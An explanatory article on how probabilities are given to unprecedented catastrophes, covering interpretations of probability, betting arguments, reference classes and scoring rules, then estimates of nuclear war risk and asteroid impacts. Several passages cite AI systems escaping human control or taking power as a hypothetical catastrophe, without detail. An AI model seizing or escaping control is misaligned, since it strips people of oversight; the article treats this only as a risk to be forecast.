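# Assigning probabilities to unprecedented risks with no frequency data

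## What it means to give a probability to something that has never happened

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Most familiar probabilities come from counting past cases. Researchers, governments and forecasters also give probabilities to catastrophes that have never happened, such as a nuclear exchange, a pandemic that kills everyone, and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It matters what these numbers are based on, because they can affect how much a society spends on prevention and how strictly it regulates.

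An insurer may say that 5% of its drivers will have an accident next year, and a scientist may say that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Both call their number a probability and do the same arithmetic with it. But the insurer has records of millions of past drivers, while the scientist has no past AI catastrophes to count, and some critics call estimates like this one guesses. Philosophers still disagree about what "probability" means, and the answer determines whether the 5% and the 10% are the same kind of thing.

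### Frequencies, propensities and credences

The basic rules of probability are largely undisputed. As the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov formulated them in 1933, no probability is negative, something certain has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. People can use these rules to calculate new probabilities from old ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the rules supply almost no numbers to start from.

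On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of comparable cases in which an event occurs. If 50,000 of a million drivers had an accident, the probability of an accident is 5%. The simplest version, which John Venn developed in the nineteenth century, counts only actual cases, and this gives odd results when there are few of them. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of landing heads, and one that somebody tosses only once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on which cases one counts. If one counts all past centuries, it is zero, because none of them contained such a catastrophe. If one counts only past centuries with superhuman AI, it is undefined, because there have been no such centuries.

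Later frequentists defined probability as the share that would emerge if the series went on forever. Richard von Mises, the best known of them, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to a single person, "has no meaning ...". By that standard, the insurer's 5% describes a population of drivers but not any one of them, and the scientist's 10% is meaningless because this century will happen only once.

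Karl Popper wanted to make sense of single-case probabilities because quantum physics is full of them. For example, physicists give a particular radium atom a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain result. His first version relied on repeatable experiments, but in later work he allowed a tendency to produce a result on one specific occasion. On that view, an AI catastrophe could have a real probability, a feature of the world's laboratories, governments and machines, even if nobody knew its value. That value would be hard to find, because we can't repeat history to see how often a catastrophe occurs, as physicists can observe many radium atoms. Donald Gillies, who defends a long-run version of the propensity theory, rejects single-case propensities because he considers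 statements about them untestable.

The remaining reading treats a probability as a credence, or subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One-off events pose no special problem on this reading, since people can be more or less confident about anything. The scientist who says 10% is reporting their own confidence. Gillies concludes in *The subjective theory* that, strictly speaking, we should refer to Ms A's probability or Mr B's and never to *the* probability, because two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ.

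Almost everyone who puts a number on an unprecedented catastrophe is stating a credence, or degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, explained what makes one credence better than another without appealing to repetition. He justified probabilities by how a person's degrees of belief fit together. According to *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event*, the idea of a "repeatable event" is dubious, because nobody knows the exact conditions of two trials well enough to call them the same.

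### The betting argument and its limit

De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey arrived at the theory independently in the late 1920s. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but de Finetti published first, because Ramsey's paper did not appear until 1931, after his death at 26. Both needed a way to measure belief. Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, and he took betting as the model of action. Anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people have no feelings about the things they take most for granted.

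Gillies describes a way to measure a person's credence in an event through betting. The person picks a number *q*, and an experimenter then picks a stake *S*. The person pays *q* × *S* in exchange for *S* if the event occurs. The experimenter may make *S* negative, which turns the person from buyer into seller. The person picks *q* without knowing which side of the bet they will be on, so they have no reason to set it above or below their credence.

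A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens. Suppose a person gives a 6% probability to this century's worst disaster being a nuclear war, 5% to its being a pandemic, and 8% to its being one or the other. A bookmaker sells this person two tickets, one for $6 that pays $100 if the worst disaster is a nuclear war, and one for $5 that pays $100 if it is a pandemic. The bookmaker also buys from the person, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 in either case. All three prices are fair by the person's own probabilities, but the person has paid $11 and received $8. If either disaster is the worst, the person collects $100 from the bookmaker and owes the bookmaker $100, so the person loses $3 whatever happens.

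| Worst disaster of the century | Person collects | Person pays out | Result, with the $3 already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Pandemic | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Something else | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an even shorter example, in which a person has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial, and would therefore pay $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. More generally, a bookmaker can build a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, that if credences obey the rules, no finite set of bets at matching prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called credences that are safe from a guaranteed loss *coherent*.

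This is weak as an argument about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several ways out: the person can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may meet one who takes the opposite side of every bet and so hands over a sure gain. With catastrophes, the winner may also be unable to use the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. Defenders reply that the bets need not take place, because it is enough to ask which odds a person regards as fair to both sides. Ramsey's own complaint about incoherent credences also avoids these objections, because it concerns consistency more than loss. Someone with the credences in the table values the same prospect at $11 when it comes as two tickets and at $8 when it comes as one.

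However, the argument only requires a person's credences to be coherent with each other, which doesn't tie any of them to the world. The person in the example can escape the trap by raising 8% to 11%, but changing the three numbers to 60%, 30% and 90% would work just as well. Followers of de Finetti add a rule for learning, which says that after some evidence comes in, the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in that claim *given* that evidence. This rule constrains how credences change but not where they start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could satisfy all of these requirements while being certain that a particular printed sentence rules the universe.

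De Finetti used to have his students write down betting quotients for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best. Any of the students could have produced coherent numbers, but the porter knew more about football. For catastrophes with no precedent, it is hard to say what would take the place of the porter's knowledge. Past frequencies are the obvious candidate, and where those are lacking, people have appealed to symmetry among the possibilities or to a forecaster's record on other questions.

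### Choosing a reference class

Ramsey thought that good credences match frequencies. If someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best credence for them to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This advice is sound, but it assumes that the person has already decided to sort toadstools by colour. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one at hand, and the base rate is how often the event has occurred within that class. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates.

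Even a car insurer has to decide which group's accident rate to apply to a customer. Suppose a customer is 23, lives in a quiet rural county and drives a delivery van, and the yearly accident rate is 9% for drivers under 25, 3% for drivers in that county and 7% for van drivers. None of these is the customer's own accident rate. Narrowing the group until it fits the customer exactly doesn't help, because it then contains only one driver, whose record is one year with an accident or one year without. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which changes depending on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname.

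Hájek (2023) argues in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless one already has some probabilities to judge it by. This is a problem for defining the right reference class as the one that takes in all the relevant evidence. The problem of choosing a class remains when probabilities are treated as credences instead of frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, against a proposal to treat doctors' probabilities for individual patients as credences, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should count. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that each of the main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, has its own version of the problem.

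An insurer can test which reference classes to use. It can price policies by age one year and by county the next, compare the predictions with the claims that come in, and keep whichever classes predict well. A forecaster of AI catastrophe could group AI with other new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or group its arrival with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, many of which went badly for the less capable. Someone else might group the forecast itself with predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. Forecasters have no similar series of outcomes to test these classes against, and the probability they reach depends mostly on which class they choose.

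### Spreading credence evenly

One old way to assign probabilities without frequencies is to give every alternative the same probability when we know of no reason to favour one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of probability on equally possible cases, and John Maynard Keynes, who criticised the idea, named it the principle of indifference. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the principle gives each door a probability of one third, which few people would dispute.

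The principle of indifference spreads credence evenly over the possibilities, so it can give the same event different probabilities depending on how one divides them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. Spreading credence evenly over side-lengths gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot, out of a maximum of one square foot, so spreading it evenly over face-areas gives 1/4. The cube's volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to solve this by looking for assignments that stay the same under every equivalent restatement of a problem, and some problems have exactly one.

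The principle of indifference gives each possible outcome the same probability, but the future of AI has no obvious division into equally likely outcomes. A person who divides it into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of one half, and a person who splits "no catastrophe" into good and middling outcomes gives it one third, though neither has learned anything about AI. Some critics of the principle conclude that a person in real ignorance should hold a range of probabilities, or none. This is close to the view of the economist Frank Knight, who thought that some uncertainties have no well-founded probability.

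### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A forecaster's record also links credence to the world. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. But calibration is not enough for skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

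Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most widely used rule in 1950. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts,

where lower is better. The logarithmic score is

−ln *q* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not,

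and again lower is better.

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true credence is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes that a disaster has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 from saying so, and 0.10 from saying either 0% or 20%. Not every plausible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and *o*, the same forecaster would expect 0.18 from reporting 10% and only 0.10 from reporting zero, and so would do best to deny any risk at all.

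The Brier and logarithmic rules treat very small probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

Scores of this kind also provide an argument for coherence that doesn't rely on betting. A person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial has squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whichever turns out true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 either way. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended a theorem of de Finetti's to a family of reasonable measures of error, showing that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

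Scoring a forecaster's accuracy requires many outcomes. A single forecast about a single century produces at most one, and if that outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to record it. People who forecast catastrophes can therefore be scored only on their forecasts about other questions.

### Chance and ignorance

Two people can state the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one is about to toss a coin known to be fair, and the other has a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, with no clue as to which. Both say 50% for heads. After one toss, the first person still says 50% for the next, but the second now says either 0% or 100%. The first person's uncertainty is due to chance and is called aleatory, while the second's is due to ignorance, can be removed by evidence, and is called epistemic.

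The extent of aleatory uncertainty outside quantum physics is disputed. The philosopher David Lewis held that in a deterministic world there are no chances between 0 and 1, which would make every other uncertainty a form of ignorance. The distinction still matters in practice because it affects how risks add up over time. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If experts are instead evenly split between two theories, one on which the yearly risk is 2% and one on which it is zero, the probability for the coming year is again 1%. But the probability over a century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%, because on the second theory the risk stays zero however many years pass.

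Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems to come from ignorance of a fixed fact, as with the trick coin, rather than from chance. People disagree over whether the methods for building advanced AI lead to systems that humans can control, and if they don't, good luck may not help much. The risk of nuclear war plainly depends more on chance events, such as a false alarm on a tense night, though we also don't know how leaders would respond.

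### Degrees of "unprecedented"

"It has never happened" covers several situations, and they leave a forecaster with very different amounts to work from.

Extreme pandemics and asteroid impacts have smaller precedents. Plagues and influenza have killed millions of people at a time, and asteroids of many sizes have struck the Earth. Researchers can estimate how often events of each size occur and extend the pattern into the tail, the rare and extreme end of the range, assuming that it continues beyond the largest event on record.

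There is no series of smaller nuclear exchanges to count. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any, and no two nuclear powers have fired nuclear weapons at each other. Historians can instead count precursors, such as crises between nuclear powers, and near misses, which are incidents that could have led to a nuclear exchange but did not. To turn a list of near misses into a probability, someone has to judge how close each one came to causing an exchange.

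Loss of control over advanced AI has no precedent, since no AI system has taken power from people and kept it. Even near misses are hard to recognise, because calling an incident a near miss assumes some knowledge of how it could have led to disaster, and nobody has seen the later steps in that process. An estimate therefore has to come from arguments about how a loss of control would unfold and from the judgment of people who have weighed those arguments.

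These situations overlap. Natural pandemics are a guide to how an engineered pathogen might spread, but there is very little evidence about how often someone would build and release one. For human extinction, none of these risks has any frequency data. Humans have survived every plague, impact and war so far, but no human record could have shown otherwise.

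## Nuclear war: estimates from quiet years and near misses

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the 80 full calendar years from 1946 to 2025 passed without a nuclear attack. Some researchers estimate the yearly probability of nuclear attack by counting these quiet years, while others start from the near misses.

### What 80 quiet years can show

The plain frequency is zero uses in 80 years, or 0%, which few people would accept as the probability for next year. The oldest way to get a better number from a record with no events in it is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* events in *n* trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is

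(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of nuclear use of 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. The rule applies the principle of indifference. Someone who follows it starts by treating every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then shifts credence towards the low rates with each year without nuclear use.

The uniform prior is a strange place to begin, since it implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more credence on rates near 0% and near 100%. It changes the formula to (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), which for no wars (*s* = 0) in 80 years (*n* = 80) gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6% a year. Statisticians offer both priors to people who know nothing about the rate, yet even after 80 years of data, the uniform prior gives an estimate about twice as high.

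One can also calculate which rates the record rules out without choosing a starting point. If the probability of nuclear use were *p* every year, the chance of 80 quiet years in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. At a rate of 10% a year, only about one in 4,600 such periods would be quiet. But 45% would be quiet at a rate of 1% and 92% at a rate of 0.1%, so the record favours the lower of those two rates by only about two to one. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied the same test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got a bound of 8%. They conceded that many readers would find this too high to be a useful check on their model.

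The answer also depends on what counts as the event and when the count begins.

| Event | Years | Events | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use in war, 1946–2025 | 80 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Any nuclear use in war, 1945–2025 | 81 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war killing 10 million people, 1945–2025 | 81 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Counting 1945 as a year of nuclear war doubles Laplace's estimate and triples the other estimate, but there are good reasons to leave it out. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that the United States invented the bomb during the war and had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and that neither can happen again. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that because Japan did not know such weapons existed, the possibility of their use could not have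 pressed it to surrender beforehand.

In the last row of the table, Laplace's rule gives a nuclear war that kills 10 million people a probability of 1.2%, the same as for nuclear use in general. Such a war is only one kind of nuclear use, so it should be less likely, unless every use leads to such a war. The rule would also give 1.2% for a war that kills a billion people, because that hasn't happened either.

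Counting years also treats them all alike. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If that is right, the risk in a future year depends mostly on whether the year contains another such crisis, and a count of quiet years cannot account for that.

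### Whether survivors see a biased record

Baum and colleagues also point out that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years. Anyone looking back will therefore always find a past without such a war, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković and colleagues named this hidden part of history the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left nobody to study them.

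Suppose a person in 1945 is evenly split between two theories. On the safe theory, the yearly risk of a war that kills everyone is 0.1%, and on the dangerous one it is 3%. Humanity's chance of surviving 80 years is 92% on the safe theory and 9% on the dangerous one. If humanity does survive, ordinary updating implies that the person's credence in the dangerous theory should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the strongest form of the shadow argument is right, it should stay at 50%, because anyone able to update was bound to find that humanity had survived.

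Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that there is any bias to correct. The usual example is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of a dozen marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to think that they meant to miss. The two sides disagree about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence or must be taken for granted before weighing anything else. The critics' view fits the 1945 example better. A person who believed the dangerous theory would have expected to be dead by 2025, so being alive is a surprise that the safe theory explains.

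The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters little for most nuclear estimates. A war that killed 10 million people, or even a billion, would have left survivors to record it. The shadow applies only to wars that leave almost nobody alive, so it barely affects the count of years without any nuclear use.

### Counting close calls

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that comes up heads if there is a nuclear war. A long run of tails is weak evidence about the chance of heads. But if some of the coins teetered on edge before falling, as in a near miss, those tosses provide some evidence too.

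In 2008 he turned this idea into a formula for a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. As Baum and colleagues set it out,

yearly rate of war = rate of initiating events × P(major crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war),

where each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Hellman found three possible initiating events in about 50 years: the Cuban crisis itself, a threat by Ronald Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That makes 0.06 a year. One of the three became a major crisis, which makes 0.33. No crisis has led to nuclear use, so the last two steps had no record at all, and he let each of them range from 0.1 to 0.5. The result runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and the whole of that 25-fold spread comes from the two steps without data. Baum and colleagues add that the first two steps deserved ranges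 too, because with slightly different luck history would have supplied one initiating event, or five.

In 2022 the nuclear specialist J. Peter Scoblic published a critique of a nuclear forecast, and a commenter tried to replace the guesswork with counting by using a longer list of incidents. The commenter took 16 close calls over the 69 years from 1953. Laplace's rule then gives a 17/71, or 24%, chance of a close call in a year. None of the 16 led to a nuclear detonation, so the same rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6%, chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year, slightly below the commenter's own figure of 1.4%.

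The close calls do almost no work in this calculation. With *k* close calls in *n* years, the product is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × 1/(*k* + 2),

which is close to 1/(*n* + 2) unless *k* is very small. A list of 60 close calls would give 1.4% and a list of three would give 1.1%, while the quiet years alone give 1/71, or 1.4%. A longer list means more opportunities for war, but it also means more occasions on which war did not follow, and the two effects cancel. Close calls can shift the estimate only if somebody judges how close they were.

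Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how likely it was to end in war. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year and Bundy's imply 0.015%.

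Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% for this incident, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. By other accounts, which Baum and colleagues also cite, the submarine never came close to firing the torpedo.

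In his more recent estimate, Hellman drops the separate steps and looks only for the right power of ten. He thinks 10% a year is too high, given 66 years without nuclear use. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean surviving about a thousand years and some 15 crises like Cuba. That leaves about 1% a year, which makes nuclear war more likely than not over an 85-year lifetime. His case against 0.1% depends on Kennedy's estimate of the risk in Cuba being closer to the truth than Bundy's. Fifteen crises are almost certain to produce a war if each carries a one-in-three chance, but the total risk is only 14% if each carries a chance of one in 100.

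### Lundgren on the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated how likely the Cold War had been to turn nuclear. For the Cuban crisis, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's figures to get 21.3%. He assumed that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and would then have followed half the time. Since no such provocation occurred, he used Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, to lower the figure to 11.5%. He then treated all the other crises of the period as equivalent to one more Cuban crisis. Since those also ended peacefully, he lowered the risk again, to 7.5% for each of the two, or 14.3% combined.

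False alarms and accidents contributed more. Lundgren weighted each known or suspected mishap by how easily somebody could have taken it for an attack, for a total of 100 units of risk, and counted one case in which somebody did. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors without hard evidence that it was a false alarm. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since Petrov was right, but Lundgren reasoned that the Soviet system had erred and that Petrov had departed from procedure. The estimated chance of war by mishap during the Cold War is 34.9% with this incident in the data and 14.6% without it.

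Crises and mishaps together come to 44.3%. Lundgren then added the chance that a conventional world war would have broken out and turned nuclear, and allowed for mishaps and crises that could have occurred but did not, which raised the total to 60.9%, or about 2.1% a year. When he halved or doubled all ten of his main inputs to make war less likely, the total fell to 16.4%. When he did the same to make war more likely, it rose to 94.7%. He warns that this range does not justify believing whatever one likes. But many of the inputs are his own estimates, such as the 65% chance that a general conventional war would turn nuclear, and no data show that they are right even to within a factor of two.

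### Barrett and colleagues on false alarms

Barrett and colleagues had more data because they studied only inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, which engineers also use for nuclear reactors. In the American system, an alarm has to pass through three conferences. The first meets whenever a sensor picks up a possible missile, the second if another kind of sensor agrees, and the third brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983, the first met between 43 and 255 times a year, and the second met either twice a year or not at all. As far as the public knows, the third has never met.

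Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion in the United States or Russia when an alarm had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin decided to wait. To estimate the probability of failure for steps that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. After one such alarm without a launch, the rule gives a one-in-three chance that the next will lead to a launch.

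If false alarms had been rarer than Barrett and colleagues assumed, this method's estimate of the risk would fall by less than one might expect. Fewer alarms would mean fewer chances for a mistake, but also less evidence that the people in charge can be trusted to recognize a false alarm.

Their preprint gives a median risk of inadvertent nuclear war of 0.9% a year, with a mean of 2% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3%. They noticed that their median for inadvertent war alone was about the same as Hellman's 1% for nuclear war from all causes. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, unless nearly all nuclear wars would start by mistake.

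### A model without a total

Five years later two of the same researchers, Baum and Barrett, worked with Robert de Neufville on a model with 14 scenarios, meant to cover every important route to nuclear war. In six, a state attacks first on purpose, after a crisis, a proxy war or a direct conventional war that escalates either deliberately or against the wishes of both sides. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack. Four of those begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four begin with a false alarm. The model multiplies how often each scenario starts by the chance that it ends in war, then adds the results to get the yearly rate of war.

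Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted them by scenario. They declined to calculate a total probability, writing that it would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong. It would require judging how near each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. One study they cite argues that many of the incidents came quite close, and another that none since 1945 did. The list also over-represents American incidents, because the United States is more open about its accidents than other nuclear powers. The researchers also searched harder for wars than for terrorist plots.

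### Asking experts for the whole number

Another approach is to ask informed people for the overall probability directly, without estimating each step. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with top records on short-range questions. It asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Alexander Sorg presented a later version at Harvard in October 2025, and the abstract in the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) reports the same medians for the experts and superforecasters.

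The expert figure comes to roughly 0.25% a year over about 20 years, and the superforecaster figure to 0.05%. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of a war of this size in the next 20 years, based on 81 years without one. Most participants therefore thought the risk was much lower than the rule implies. Participants with low estimates pointed to the long success of deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most nuclear states. Those with high estimates cited current wars, new nuclear powers and the decay of arms control treaties.

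Participants put in a median of nine hours' work and about 4,200 words of explanation each, but the experts' estimate was still five times the superforecasters'. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack occurred, which had an 80% chance of happening if the experts' estimate was right.

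### Two forecasts for London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong tournament record, estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a given person in London in the next month. The group combined eight forecasts to get 24 in a million, and on that basis did not recommend leaving the city (Samotsvety 2022). Scoblic replied with his own figure for each step of the estimate.

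| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Well-informed person fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Death in London within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic described his result as an order of magnitude higher, and by these figures it is about 15 times higher. The two sides nearly agree about the chance of a nuclear exchange. Most of the gap comes from the second and third rows. Scoblic traced both to an old question in nuclear strategy about whether anyone can keep a nuclear war limited once it begins. He thought that an 18% chance of a strike on London assumed a confident answer to a question on which strategists have always disagreed, and that 50% would be a reasonable starting point.

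The forecasters answered that disagreement does not make 50% the neutral choice. They listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation as far as London. Complete ignorance, they noted, would give each of them 25%. Scoblic asked why the list shouldn't also include containment on a single battlefield, in a single region, and in Ukraine and its neighbours, which would make a strike on London seem even less likely. Neither side had a way to decide which list was correct, which is the same difficulty as with the factory's cubes.

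The forecasters and Scoblic also disagreed about the third row, partly because they had different people in mind. The forecasters meant readers who would leave London at early signs of escalation, while Scoblic had pictured people trying to get out after nuclear weapons had gone off in Europe. He accepted that readers who planned to leave early would have better odds.

Scoblic and the forecasters also disagreed about how to average estimates. Scoblic had started from an average of published estimates, 0.38% a year for an exchange between the United States and Russia. The forecasters said that the geometric mean of the odds, calculated from the same estimates, was 0.13%. The choice of average makes a large difference when estimates are far apart. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 0.01% is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.1%. The forecasters' own result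 also depended on how they combined estimates. They had left out the highest and lowest of the eight forecasts, and including them would have lowered the result from 24 in a million to 3.1 in a million.

In October 2022 Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. This is one of the few nuclear forecasts whose deadline has passed. Russia did not use one, but a single outcome is poor evidence about whether 16% was too high.

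### How far these numbers are frequencies

Researchers estimating the risk of nuclear war can count years without nuclear use, alarms in the American warning system and, with some argument over definitions, major crises. They cannot measure how often a crisis or a believed alarm leads to nuclear war, because none has. Every estimate that goes beyond counting quiet years therefore relies on someone's subjective probability for that step.

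Agreement among such estimates is weaker confirmation when they share sources. Beard, a researcher on extinction risk at Cambridge, compared four estimates, including those of Hellman, Lundgren, and Barrett and colleagues. Because the methods differed, Beard was fairly confident that the risk of nuclear war was around 0.1% a year and possibly much higher. But Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman, and both Hellman and Lundgren relied on what Kennedy and Bundy said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

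The quiet years set a rough upper limit, since a steady rate of much more than 4% a year is hard to reconcile with them, but they do little to distinguish between lower rates. For example, the superforecasters' median for a war that kills 10 million people comes to about 0.05% a year, and Lundgren's total for the Cold War comes to about 2% a year. A steady rate of 0.05% would produce 80 quiet years 96% of the time, and a rate of 2% would produce them 20% of the time, so the record is about five times as likely under the lower rate. Someone with firm views about deterrence could reasonably set that aside. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers argue that forecasters could calibrate themselves on nuclear questions only if there were many more cases of nuclear use and near misses to learn from. One of them, James Acton, has studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and believes in probabilistic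 forecasting, but he has said that he cannot estimate the probability of nuclear use even to an order of magnitude.

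## Pandemics and asteroids: extrapolating from smaller events

Unlike nuclear exchanges, asteroid impacts and epidemics come in many sizes, so researchers can extend the trend from the small ones to sizes nobody has recorded. This works best for asteroids.

### Asteroids

According to NASA's rounded figures, an object 4 metres wide hits the Earth about once a year and one 25 metres wide about once a century. The larger object is about six times as wide and 100 times as rare, so the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 2.5. If the same rule held for larger objects, an asteroid one kilometre wide would hit about once in a million years. NASA's estimate is about once in 700,000 years.

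The match is good evidence for the method because NASA estimates the frequency of large asteroid impacts independently of the impact record. Astronomers count asteroids through telescopes and calculate how often their orbits bring them into the Earth's path. The rule is less accurate for intermediate sizes. For an object 140 metres wide, it gives one impact in about 7,400 years, compared with NASA's estimate of one in 20,000.

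Researchers also need to know how large an asteroid has to be to cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes how they can find out without having observed such an impact. They can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy it takes to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Most estimates of the minimum width start at about a kilometre.

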